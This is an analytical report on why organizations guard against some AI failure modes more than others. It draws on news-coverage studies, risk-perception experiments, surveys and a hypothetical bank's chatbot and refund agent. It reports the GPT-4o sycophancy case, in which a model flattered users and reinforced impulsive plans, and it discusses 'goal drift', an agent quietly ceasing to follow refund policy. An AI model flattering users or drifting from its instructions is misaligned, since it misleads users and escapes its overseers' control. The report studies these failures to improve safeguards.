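|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.4% | 36.8% | 28.9% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.6% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% |
| Safety failures and limitations | 20.1% | 18.9% | 14.8% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% |
| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
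| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 9.2% | 10.9% | 8.2% |

In the US, discrimination and toxicity received almost exactly as much coverage as safety failures. This seems to count against the idea that firms focus on toxic output because the news covers it heavily, but the categories are too broad to settle the question. Discrimination and toxicity includes both abusive content and unfair decisions. Safety failures include ordinary unreliability as well as AI that pursues its own goals, which might account for very little of the coverage.

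Coverage also varies with an outlet's politics. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning US outlets, compared with 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones. The right-leaning outlets often complained of bias against conservatives, while the left-leaning ones reported on hate speech and discrimination against people of color. On safety failures, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about human extinction. Two managers at the bank could therefore both worry about "biased AI" or "unsafe AI" and want different safeguards.

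These percentages come mostly from free news sources. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles they selected, because the rest were missing or blocked. Bank executives may well read the paywalled publications.

### Whether one AI risk crowds out another

Some critics think talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, took this view and urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. If the editorial is right, warnings about a distant catastrophe make it harder to get attention for a problem like a discriminatory refund system.

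Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

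The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment, but the smaller rise in the third was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = .051). In the larger third experiment, the rating was instead 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain.

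In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and they thought immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. This result resembles the German survey in which the end of humanity and AI decisions about loans received almost the same risk rating.

The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one AI risk doesn't automatically make people worry less about another. They can't rule out a slower effect, since participants read only a few headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect.

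They also can't show what happens to budgets. People can become more worried about one risk without worrying less about another, but a tester can't spend the same hour on both. Suppose the bank divides 1,000 hours of testing between toxic output and a catastrophic fault in proportion to its managers' concern, which is 7 for the first and 4 for the second. Toxic output gets 7/11 of the time, or 636 hours. If a news story raises concern about the catastrophic fault to 5, toxic output gets 7/12, or 583 hours, even though the managers are as worried about it as before. It would keep its 636 hours only if the total grew to about 1,091, though a frightening story might persuade the bank to pay for the extra hours.

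### Why incident databases repeat the news's choices

Two prominent databases of AI incidents get much of their material from the news, so a manager who consults them because he or she distrusts the headlines still depends heavily on press coverage. One belongs to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Its system uses a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD acknowledges that the incidents it finds are probably only a subset of the total.

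The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others get attention intermittently. A shrinking share doesn't mean that a problem is going away. If reports of one kind of incident stay at 200 a year while the total rises from 1,000 to 4,000, their share falls from 20 percent to 5. The trend also depends on which total is used. According to the web page for the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have declined as a share of all AI news.

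The other database, the AI Incident Database, is a public collection of news stories and other reports of AI failures. TIME reported in January 2026 that the database's reports of malicious use had increased eightfold since 2022, whereas reports of discrimination and misinformation fell in 2025. The increase could reflect more scams, more interest from journalists, or both. Deepfake scams are prominent in reporting and therefore in the database's trends, according to a roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026). The roundup also describes a cluster of incidents involving AI agents, so these databases do capture at least some new kinds of failure.

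A simple formula shows how large the distortion could be:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone notices × share of those that reach the news

Suppose there are 100 cases of toxic output at banks in a year. People notice 90 percent of them, and 20 percent of those reach the news, so a database built from news reports would record 18. Suppose there are also 2,000 cases of goal drift, but people notice only 5 percent, and 1 percent of those reach the news, so the database would record one. Toxic output would look 18 times as common as goal drift when it was really one-twentieth as common. Correcting a real database would require estimating what share of each type of failure people notice and what share of those cases reach the news. Research that matches recorded incidents with company filings has the same problem.

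Agreement between the news and a database about which failures are common is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both can rely on the same journalists and repeat the same errors. Allaham and colleagues, for instance, took some of their search terms from articles in the AI Incident Database.

### Four questions about each failure

The bank can ask four questions to predict which failures the stations will enlarge. Is there a victim with a face? Is there a screenshot? Is there an expert who speaks for the risk? Is there a regulator who owns it? The answers for its six failure modes might look like this:

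| Failure mode | Victim with a face | Screenshot | Expert who speaks for it | Regulator who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | The insulted customer | Yes, one message is enough | Researchers on online abuse | Often unclear |
| Discriminatory decisions | Only after someone compares many cases | No, one refusal looks ordinary | Civil rights groups and fairness researchers | Equality or consumer authority |
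| Leaks of private data | The customer whose balance leaked | Yes | Security researchers | Data protection authority |
| Wrong answers | The customer who paid an unexpected charge | Yes, if the customer kept the chat | Consumer advocates | Consumer or banking authority |
| Goal drift | None, because customers gain from it | No, the evidence is spread over hundreds of cases | AI safety researchers | None with a clear duty |
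| Fault in a shared model | None until it happens, then thousands | Not before it happens | Specialists in financial stability | Several, each with part of the problem |

The attention a failure gets from journalists, experts and regulators does not measure how much harm it does. A journalist can report a failure more easily when there is a victim and a screenshot. An expert can keep a risk in public view even when there has been no incident, as happened with existential risk on Twitter. A regulator can do the same by requiring firms to report a failure, but can also narrow attention, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with a fumigant.

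Goal drift at the bank has no obvious victim, screenshot or regulator, so mostly experts draw attention to it. If their warnings reach the bank as stories about humanity losing control of AI, managers may not connect them with an agent that has stopped checking refund claims.

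## How an organization's routines turn attention into safeguards

A manager's worry about the bank's refund agent protects no one until someone writes a test, sets a limit or pays for monitoring. The studies of risk perception don't cover this step, but research on repeated choices, company finances and software releases helps explain why some worries lead to safeguards and others don't.

### Learning from a clean record

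Firms often learn about a failure from their own experience instead of from statistics, and people who learn this way tend to give rare events too little weight. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 Technion students choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble with its probabilities. The other half saw two buttons, and each click showed a random outcome from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

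One of the six problems resembles a decision about whether to pay for a safeguard. The students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the description, 64 percent chose the certain loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

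Much of the difference came from small samples. The students clicked a median of 15 times per problem, and 78 percent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Recent outcomes also influenced choices more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75 percent of the final choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half.

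Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events when they decide from experience. Fox and Hadar suggested that sampling error explains the result, but Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that other causes contribute. If Fox and Hadar are right, a firm could solve the problem by collecting more data. More data would help less if managers also give too much weight to the past few months.

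A firm's sample is usually very small. Suppose a failure has a 2 percent chance of happening at a firm in any year, and the years are independent. The chance that the firm sees no case in five years is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About 90 percent of firms with a 2 percent annual risk would have a clean record after five years, and based on that record alone, they would estimate their risk at zero. Another 9 percent would have had one case, which suggests an annual risk of 20 percent, ten times the true figure. The average of all the firms' estimates would be correct, but no single firm would be close. A firm also can't learn much from a clean record about which of two risks it faces, because five years without a case are 90 percent likely if the annual risk is 2 percent and 99 percent likely if it is 0.2 percent.

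Firms can enlarge the sample by sharing their records. Fifty firms with five years of records each have 250 years of experience between them. If each firm has a 2 percent chance of the failure in any year, the chance that none of them has seen it is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This works only if the failures are independent. If all 50 firms use the same model and a fault in it would hit them all at once, five years without the failure at 50 firms are no more informative than five years without it at one. Shared records could help the bank estimate the risk of leaks, but they would be of little help in estimating the risk of a fault in a shared model.

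Experience can also limit how large a loss people imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's research on flood plains, where managers seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from floods they had recently lived through.

People in the same firm may disagree because they learned about a risk in different ways. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, whereas few doctors have ever seen one. At the bank, a risk committee might read a consultant's description of goal drift while the engineers watch thousands of refunds go through without trouble. The committee may then give the risk too much weight and the engineers too little.

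We can't tell from the experiment how large this effect is in a company. Each point was worth two cents, and the researchers counted any outcome with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare. The faults a bank worries about most are much rarer and more expensive.

### Overreacting to a near miss

Firms that come close to a disaster can make the opposite mistake. In *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, Dessaint and Matray (2017) studied 15 major hurricanes that struck the United States between 1989 and 2008. Using the financial records of 11,948 firms, they compared firms headquartered just outside a disaster zone with firms farther away. They took cash holdings as a sign of how much managers feared a sudden shortage of money.

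After a hurricane, nearby firms held more cash, although the storm had not hit them and did not make another one more likely. The increase peaked after about six months at 1.16 percent of total assets, or roughly 15 million dollars per firm, and disappeared within two years. Firms reacted almost as strongly the second time a hurricane struck nearby, but not at all from the third time on.

Dessaint and Matray estimate that a hurricane costs a firm about 14 million dollars and that the nearby firms had a 6 to 9 percent chance of being hit, which makes the expected loss 0.8 to 1.3 million dollars. Comparing a 15 million dollar reserve with that expected loss probably exaggerates the mistake, because a firm that insures itself needs a reserve large enough to cover the whole loss. The reserve costs the firm what it gives up by not using the money elsewhere. The timing is stronger evidence of bias,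 because if a 15 million dollar reserve was sensible after the storm, it was also sensible before the storm and two years later.

If the managers had been learning about a risk they had previously ignored, they should have reduced their reserves slowly, over many years without a hurricane. Damage to the regional economy also seems an unlikely explanation, because US firms exposed to earthquakes increased their cash after violent earthquakes in other countries, which could hardly have damaged the local economy.

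Professional investors react similarly. In *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk*, Alok, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found that fund managers in a disaster region avoided stocks from the disaster zone much more than distant managers did, and that this aversion faded with time. In *Do salient climatic risks affect shareholder voting?*, Fich and Xu (2025) analyzed 357,649 votes by institutional investors on environmental proposals and found that mutual funds in areas a hurricane had just struck were more likely to support such proposals, even at companies the storm had not affected.

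The bank might react the same way if a competitor's chatbot insulted a customer. It could buy an expensive filter within weeks and stop maintaining it two years later, when nobody mentions the incident. But unlike a nearby hurricane, a failure at another bank may reveal a fault in a model that both banks use, so the bank should check whether it has the same fault before deciding how strongly to react.

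### Failures missing from the list

A firm can also neglect a failure because nobody put it on the list. In the experiment with diagrams of why a car won't start, people who saw an incomplete diagram assigned too small a share to "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues report that most of the missing share went to the causes the diagram still named.

| Cause of starting failure | Share given by people who saw the full diagram | Share given by people who saw the shortened diagram |
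|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

The battery, fuel system and engine together gained about 32 percentage points, although nothing had made them more likely to fail.

A second study repeated this result and found that people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) adds that people judged a diagram with half the causes missing to be about as complete as the full one.

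Many firms keep a risk register, a list of known risks with a rating and a responsible person for each. Suppose the bank's register contains toxic output, leaks of private data, wrong answers and a line for "other". If managers respond as the people in the experiment did, they will take most of the testing hours needed for goal drift, which the register doesn't name, and give them to the three named failures. They may also think the bank needs fewer hours in total. The register would have this effect even if nobody at the bank found toxic output especially frightening.

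The experiment measured estimates, not spending, so this is a prediction about budgets. A manager can test it easily by giving two groups different versions of the register and asking each to divide the same number of hours.

### A known failure without a test

Listing a failure as a risk may not be enough if nobody measures it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning it did too much to please users. It flattered them and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

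OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), is longer and also explains why the company's checks didn't stop the release.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

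The company had several kinds of checks in place before the release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations that can block a release | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, with tests on topics such as suicide and health | None of them tracked sycophancy |
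| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | Made-up information and misleading behavior | OpenAI used these more to track progress than to block releases |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the hands-on testers had no explicit instructions to look for it. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

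OpenAI therefore had to choose between favorable figures and a vague feeling among some of its testers. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. Those responses were not an independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used the same kind of rating to judge whether it was ready. A model that had learned to please people would likely do well in that trial.

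The company completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before its general release.

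OpenAI wrote both accounts after a public failure, so it had hindsight and a reason to show that it had learned from the mistake. Neither account includes how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If testers objected to five of every 20 updates, and one of those five was harmful, blocking every release they objected to would stop the harmful update but delay four harmless ones. The delays may be worthwhile, but one case isn't enough evidence to show that.

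The case is still good evidence that knowing about a failure doesn't automatically lead to a safeguard. According to the same account, OpenAI already had extensive evaluations for privacy and for content its models should not produce. An evaluator can recognize an insult in a single message, whereas sycophancy depends on the user and the situation and can be hard to separate from ordinary friendliness.

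Goal drift would take even more work for the bank to test. The bank could test its chatbot for insults by checking 1,000 messages. To test whether its agent drifts over 500 refund cases, it might need 100 separate runs, or 50,000 decisions, and someone would have to determine which of them broke the policy. A manager who fears both failures equally could still end up with a good test for insults and none for drift.

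### From an incident to a change in policy

A safeguard also needs an owner who has to act when a test fails or an incident happens. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey of executives at large organizations in Europe and the Middle East. The polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 of them in September 2026, according to Nordqvist's *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (2026). IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in persuading firms that their oversight is inadequate.

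Eighty percent of the executives surveyed said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. Of those organizations, 40 percent changed their AI governance policy or framework in response, or 32 percent of all organizations in the survey.

Responsibility for AI was clear in general but not for particular failures. Almost all the executives (98 percent) said their organization had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when asked who would answer for harm caused by an AI agent, only 17 percent chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Only 37 percent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. Only 21 percent continuously monitored AI risks from suppliers and other third parties, where a fault in a shared model would begin.

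These figures suggest that attention from senior leaders often doesn't change the rules. But as Nordqvist points out, a firm that doesn't change its policy may still have retrained its staff or fixed its software. Some incidents also don't justify a new policy, and a firm that rewrites its rules after every incident could be making the same mistake as the firms near the hurricanes.

The survey doesn't show whether vivid failures lead to more changes than other kinds, because the published results don't separate incidents by type. IBM's examples of incidents include agent failures, exposed data, wrong decisions and security breaches, but not toxic output.

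### When committees, specialists and procedures help

Organizations can also correct their members' errors. Chicago Booth's *Not Beyond Repair* describes research by Joshua Klayman, Richard Larrick and Chip Heath, who call practices that do this "cognitive repairs". They propose that these repairs explain how people with so many documented flaws in their reasoning can still achieve so much together.

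The hurricane research provides some support. Dessaint and Matray found that large firms increased their cash holdings less than small and medium-sized ones, partly because they made more decisions collectively. But they measured collective decision-making crudely, by counting how often the word "committee" appeared in a firm's official filings. Large firms also reacted less because they could borrow more easily and depended less on the local economy.

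A committee is most likely to help if its members bring different knowledge and think separately before they meet. Suppose each of six members has an 80 percent chance of overlooking goal drift. If they think independently, the chance that all of them overlook it is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. If they all start from the same risk register, which omits goal drift, the chance could stay close to 80 percent. In that case, enlarging the committee wouldn't help much, but it might help to have members write their own lists first, as in the bank's rating exercise.

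Specialists help when they know the particular system well. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject judged the causes missing from a diagram more accurately, but still didn't fully correct for them. The mechanics in the original experiment fit this pattern, moving about 41 percent of the missing causes' share to "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same shortened diagram. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other.

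Nobody has as much experience with modern AI agents as those mechanics had with cars. Expertise in a related field doesn't guarantee sound judgment of risk either, since the fund managers who overreacted to disasters judged investment risk for a living.

Training people to think better has a mixed record. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and on how to match their confidence to their knowledge. They became somewhat less overconfident, but they still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of their answers. Only 83 percent of those answers were correct, while odds that high would be justified only if at least 98 percent were.

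Another approach is to change how an organization presents a decision (choice architecture) instead of how people think (debiasing). *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions* reviews experiments on both and notes a lack of research comparing them. There is therefore little basis for telling a firm that one generally works better than the other.

The bank can still choose procedures that address a specific problem. If it worries about overreacting to news, it can set a review date for each safeguard it adds after an incident, which would also stop useful safeguards from lapsing unnoticed. If its tests miss problems that staff notice, it can let a tester pause a release until someone else has investigated. It can also name one person who must respond when the refund agent breaks the policy, since making the board responsible doesn't settle who will look at the cases.

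Procedures can also make people take more risks. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged so much building on the flood plain that average yearly losses rose. If the bank adds a monitor to its refund agent and then raises the agent's limit from $100 to $5,000, it could lose more money than it did without the monitor.

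## Recording what an organization guards against

The rating exercise gave the bank a forecast of which failures will get attention. To check the forecast, the bank has to record what it does about each failure. The people who fill in this inventory should not have seen the forecast, because they might then find what they expect. The inventory doesn't show whether the bank does too much or too little.

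### Starting from an outside list

Managers who list failures from memory will probably leave out the same ones their safeguards don't cover. An outside catalog, such as the MIT AI Risk Repository, reduces this problem. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks into seven domains, which the study of news in six countries used, and 24 narrower types. The repository's 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

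The 24 types suit an inventory better than the domains because they separate abusive content from unfair decisions. They also have definitions, which prevent misunderstandings. Slattery and colleagues point out that "privacy" can mean either that a model doesn't leak its training data or that people are free from government surveillance.

The repository also classifies risks by cause, based on whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The bank can use these distinctions to split an entry that is too broad. If a fraudster tricks the chatbot into revealing a balance, the bank needs a different safeguard than if the chatbot confuses two customers with the same name.

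Four of the bank's six failures easily match a type in the catalog, but the other two are harder to place. Goal drift could count as misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users, or as a lack of robustness, meaning that the system doesn't work reliably under varying conditions. The fault in a shared model resembles the multi-agent risks, which include cascading failures among AI systems, but it could also stop agents that never interacted. The bank should therefore give each of these two failures its own line.

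A catalog made from published lists also omits whatever those lists omit. Only 7 percent of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, so the bank should add any failures missing from the catalog that its employees named in the rating exercise. If it decides that a type of failure doesn't apply, it should write down why, so that people can later tell the exclusion was deliberate and not an oversight.

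### What to record for each failure

The bank also needs a complete list of its AI systems, including those that nobody registered. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports that 52 percent of department-level AI projects at technology companies run without formal approval or oversight. The bank can find some of its own unapproved projects through expense claims and network logs. If one branch has built its own agent to answer complaints, that agent may have no safeguards, and an inventory of approved systems would miss it.

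For each system and each failure, the bank records five things:

- **Money:** what it spent on this failure in the past 12 months, including software and outside testers
- **Staff:** how much working time went into it
- **Tests:** what each test measures, how often it runs and when it last ran
- **Release-blocking rules:** which result stops a release, who can enforce the rule and whether anyone ever has
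- **Owner:** the person who has to act when something goes wrong

Each entry can expose a different weakness. OpenAI's staff knew about the risk of sycophancy, for example, but the company had no test for it. A rule is also of little use if nobody has the authority to apply it. Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?* reports that only half of the technology firms in an EY poll let their ethics and governance leaders halt unsafe AI projects.

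The entries should come from invoices, timesheets and test logs, because senior managers may not know which safeguards address which failures. EY (2025) asked executives to identify the appropriate controls for five AI risks. On average, only 12 percent answered correctly, and the figure for chief risk officers was 11 percent.

An organization's spending can understate how well it is protected. The bank's $100 limit on refunds costs almost nothing to maintain but caps what a drifting agent can lose on each case. A filter against abusive language may come with the model at no extra charge. The inventory should list such safeguards even when they cost nothing.

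### Why a policy counts for less than a budget line

An organization can quickly write a responsible AI policy that covers all 24 types of risk without prioritizing any of them. Its money and working time are limited, so its budget shows which risks it prioritizes.

A survey EY (2026) published in September illustrates the difference. It covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) reports that 98 percent had a formal AI governance policy, but 26 percent could not detect unauthorized AI agents in their own systems. Of the 91 percent that were testing or using agents, about half had not updated their governance to address the risks agents pose. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) adds that 47 percent knew their organization had bypassed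 its governance process to deploy AI faster.

EY sells risk consulting and assurance, so it profits when companies conclude that their controls are weak. This matters most for the survey's finding that 92 percent of organizations that did a formal assurance review of their AI deployments found problems. The admissions about missing controls are somewhat more credible, since executives have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own companies. But EY chose the questions, and some executives who believe they can detect unauthorized agents may be wrong.

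A later and larger EY survey, conducted with Oxford Economics, had similar results. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) reports that 41 percent of 1,754 business and government leaders said their organizations let agents make or approve material decisions. Only 6 percent could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

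A budget line also has to specify which failures the money is meant to prevent. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 managers in which 47 percent reported heavy AI investment in security, privacy, governance and regulatory compliance, more than in any other area. That figure would be the same if all of the money went to preventing data leaks and none to preventing goal drift.

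### How Saeri and colleagues studied 200 companies

Outsiders rarely see a company's safeguard budget, but they can read what it publishes. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which AI risks 200 of the world's largest companies publicly acknowledge. It counted any company statement recognizing that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not the statement described a response. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the design, but did not influence the data or the analysis.

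The sample was the 100 largest listed companies by market value on December 15, 2025, plus 100 chosen at random from the next 900. In January and February 2026, the researchers searched company websites, retrieved every company's annual report and had AI agents look for documents they had missed. In June they emailed the companies to ask for corrections, and 16 replied. The final collection contained 539 documents, including 223 annual reports.

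A search for 165 terms, from "AI" to "reward hacking", found 7,085 relevant passages. The language model GPT-5.2 then classified each passage by whether it acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of the repository's 24 types.

To check the model, people independently coded a random sample of 500 passages. The researchers measured agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

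kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two coders agree on 90 percent of passages and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. Kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and a person, depending on the coder, and from 0.43 to 0.72 between two people. The model also agreed with people on specific risks about as well as people agreed with each other. A human reviewer then examined the evidence for every company and every risk and made the final decision.

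These checks make it unlikely that the model's errors explain the main results. But people often disagreed about which risk a passage described, so a small difference between two similar types of risk means little.

Because the study included all of the top 100 companies but only one in nine of the next 900, each company from the random sample counts nine times in estimates for the largest 1,000. For example, 41 of the top 100 acknowledged discrimination, and the published estimate implies that 16 of the random 100 did:

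(41 + 9 × 16) / 1,000 = 18.5 percent

### Which risks the companies acknowledged

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk, and the average across all 100 was 2.9 of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 companies acknowledged none, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 54 to 70 percent.

The table shows the types closest to the bank's six failures. It includes robustness because some companies might describe goal drift or a shared fault as a robustness problem. The last column covers developers of general-purpose AI, such as Alphabet and Meta, which build models that many other companies can adapt.

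| Type of risk | Top 100 companies | The 21 finance and insurance companies among them | The 13 general-purpose AI developers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 48% | 85% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 29% | 69% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% | 19% | 46% |
| False information | 16% | 19% | 46% |
| Toxic content | 9% | 0% | 54% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 0% | 15% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0% | 8% |

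Five risks made up more than half of the companies' acknowledgements: discrimination; weapons and cyberattacks (35 percent of the top 100); fraud and scams (29 percent); loss of privacy; and the devaluation of human creativity (25 percent). Some of these acknowledgements are about other people's use of AI. PepsiCo, for example, warns in its annual report that attackers could use AI to create new malware. The bank should keep such threats separate from failures of its chatbot and refund agent because they require different safeguards.

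Companies were more likely to acknowledge risks to which experts considered their sector vulnerable. Among the top 100, the share of companies that acknowledged a risk was 7.4 percentage points higher for each additional point on a five-point vulnerability scale. But companies in sectors that experts rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77 percent of the time.

Whether a company acknowledged a risk had no apparent relationship to how responsible experts thought the company was for addressing it, or to how severe they expected the harm to be. The experts gave companies that deploy AI their highest responsibility score for multi-agent risks, an average of 4.7 out of 5, but only one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 acknowledged these risks.

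### What the study means for the common claim

The study supports the part of the claim about new failures. Only two of the top 100 companies acknowledged misalignment, and one acknowledged multi-agent risks. Even if every statement about robustness counted as one about goal drift, the rate would be 18 percent, less than half the rate for discrimination. That figure would overstate attention to goal drift, because a company can warn that AI makes errors without considering that an agent might gradually abandon its instructions.

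Companies were less consistent about diffuse harms. None of the top 100 acknowledged that AI could concentrate power in a few hands or erode a shared sense of reality, both of which would affect whole societies. But companies acknowledged discrimination more than any other risk, and it is often diffuse too, since someone may have to compare hundreds of refusals to find it. So companies don't always ignore a harm that is hard to see in a single case.

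Toxic content did not receive the heavy attention that the claim predicts. It ranked twelfth of the 24 risks among the top 100 companies, behind false information and environmental harm. The exception is the information sector, which includes software, media, telecommunications and search companies. Experts rated only this sector extremely vulnerable to toxic content, and seven of its 18 companies in the top 100 acknowledged the risk, compared with two of the other 82. None of the 21 finance and insurance companies did, although experts considered their sector highly vulnerable.

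The general-purpose developers come closest to fitting the common claim, since seven of the 13 acknowledged toxic content and only two acknowledged misalignment. But even among them, more companies acknowledged discrimination (11) and privacy loss (nine) than toxic content. With so few companies, each one changes a rate by almost eight percentage points. The sample was also limited to publicly traded companies, so it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which might have written much more about misalignment.

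The choice of documents also affects the comparison. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, which developers write to describe individual models, so they may have missed statements about both toxic content and misalignment. Annual reports, which made up 41 percent of the documents, are written for investors, so they may leave out risks that would cost the company little.

Most importantly, a company can acknowledge a risk without guarding against it, or guard against it without acknowledging it. One company could mention misalignment in a report and do nothing about it. Another could spend millions filtering abusive content and never mention it because the filter has become routine. Companies may therefore overspend on filtering toxic content even though 9 percent acknowledge the risk, and some of the 98 percent that don't acknowledge misalignment may have safeguards against it.

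The researchers found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported at least one safeguard. Only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described safeguards without acknowledging a risk. Companies rarely connected a safeguard to a specific risk, so the researchers couldn't determine which failures the safeguards covered. EY's finding about outdated governance for agents is closer to evidence about safeguards, but it also doesn't show which failures companies had covered.

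### The bank's inventory

Suppose the bank spends 2 million dollars a year on AI safeguards. Its completed inventory, with the entries for both systems combined, might look like this:

| Failure mode | Share of budget | Full-time staff | Main test | Can a bad result block a release? | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic output | 35% | 3 | 1,000 chatbot messages before every update | Yes | Head of customer service |
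| Leaks of private data | 25% | 2 | Monthly attempts by outside testers to extract data | Yes | Data protection officer |
| Discriminatory decisions | 20% | 2 | Quarterly comparison of refusal rates | Yes | Head of compliance |
| Wrong answers | 12% | 1 | Weekly check of 200 answers | No | Chatbot manager |
| Goal drift | 5% | 0.5 | Spot checks of single refunds | No | AI committee |
| Fault in a shared model | 3% | 0 | One outage drill a year | No | Nobody |

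These invented figures match the common claim more closely than the published evidence does. The bank spends the most on toxic output, which none of the finance companies in the top 100 acknowledged. A real bank's budget might be very different.

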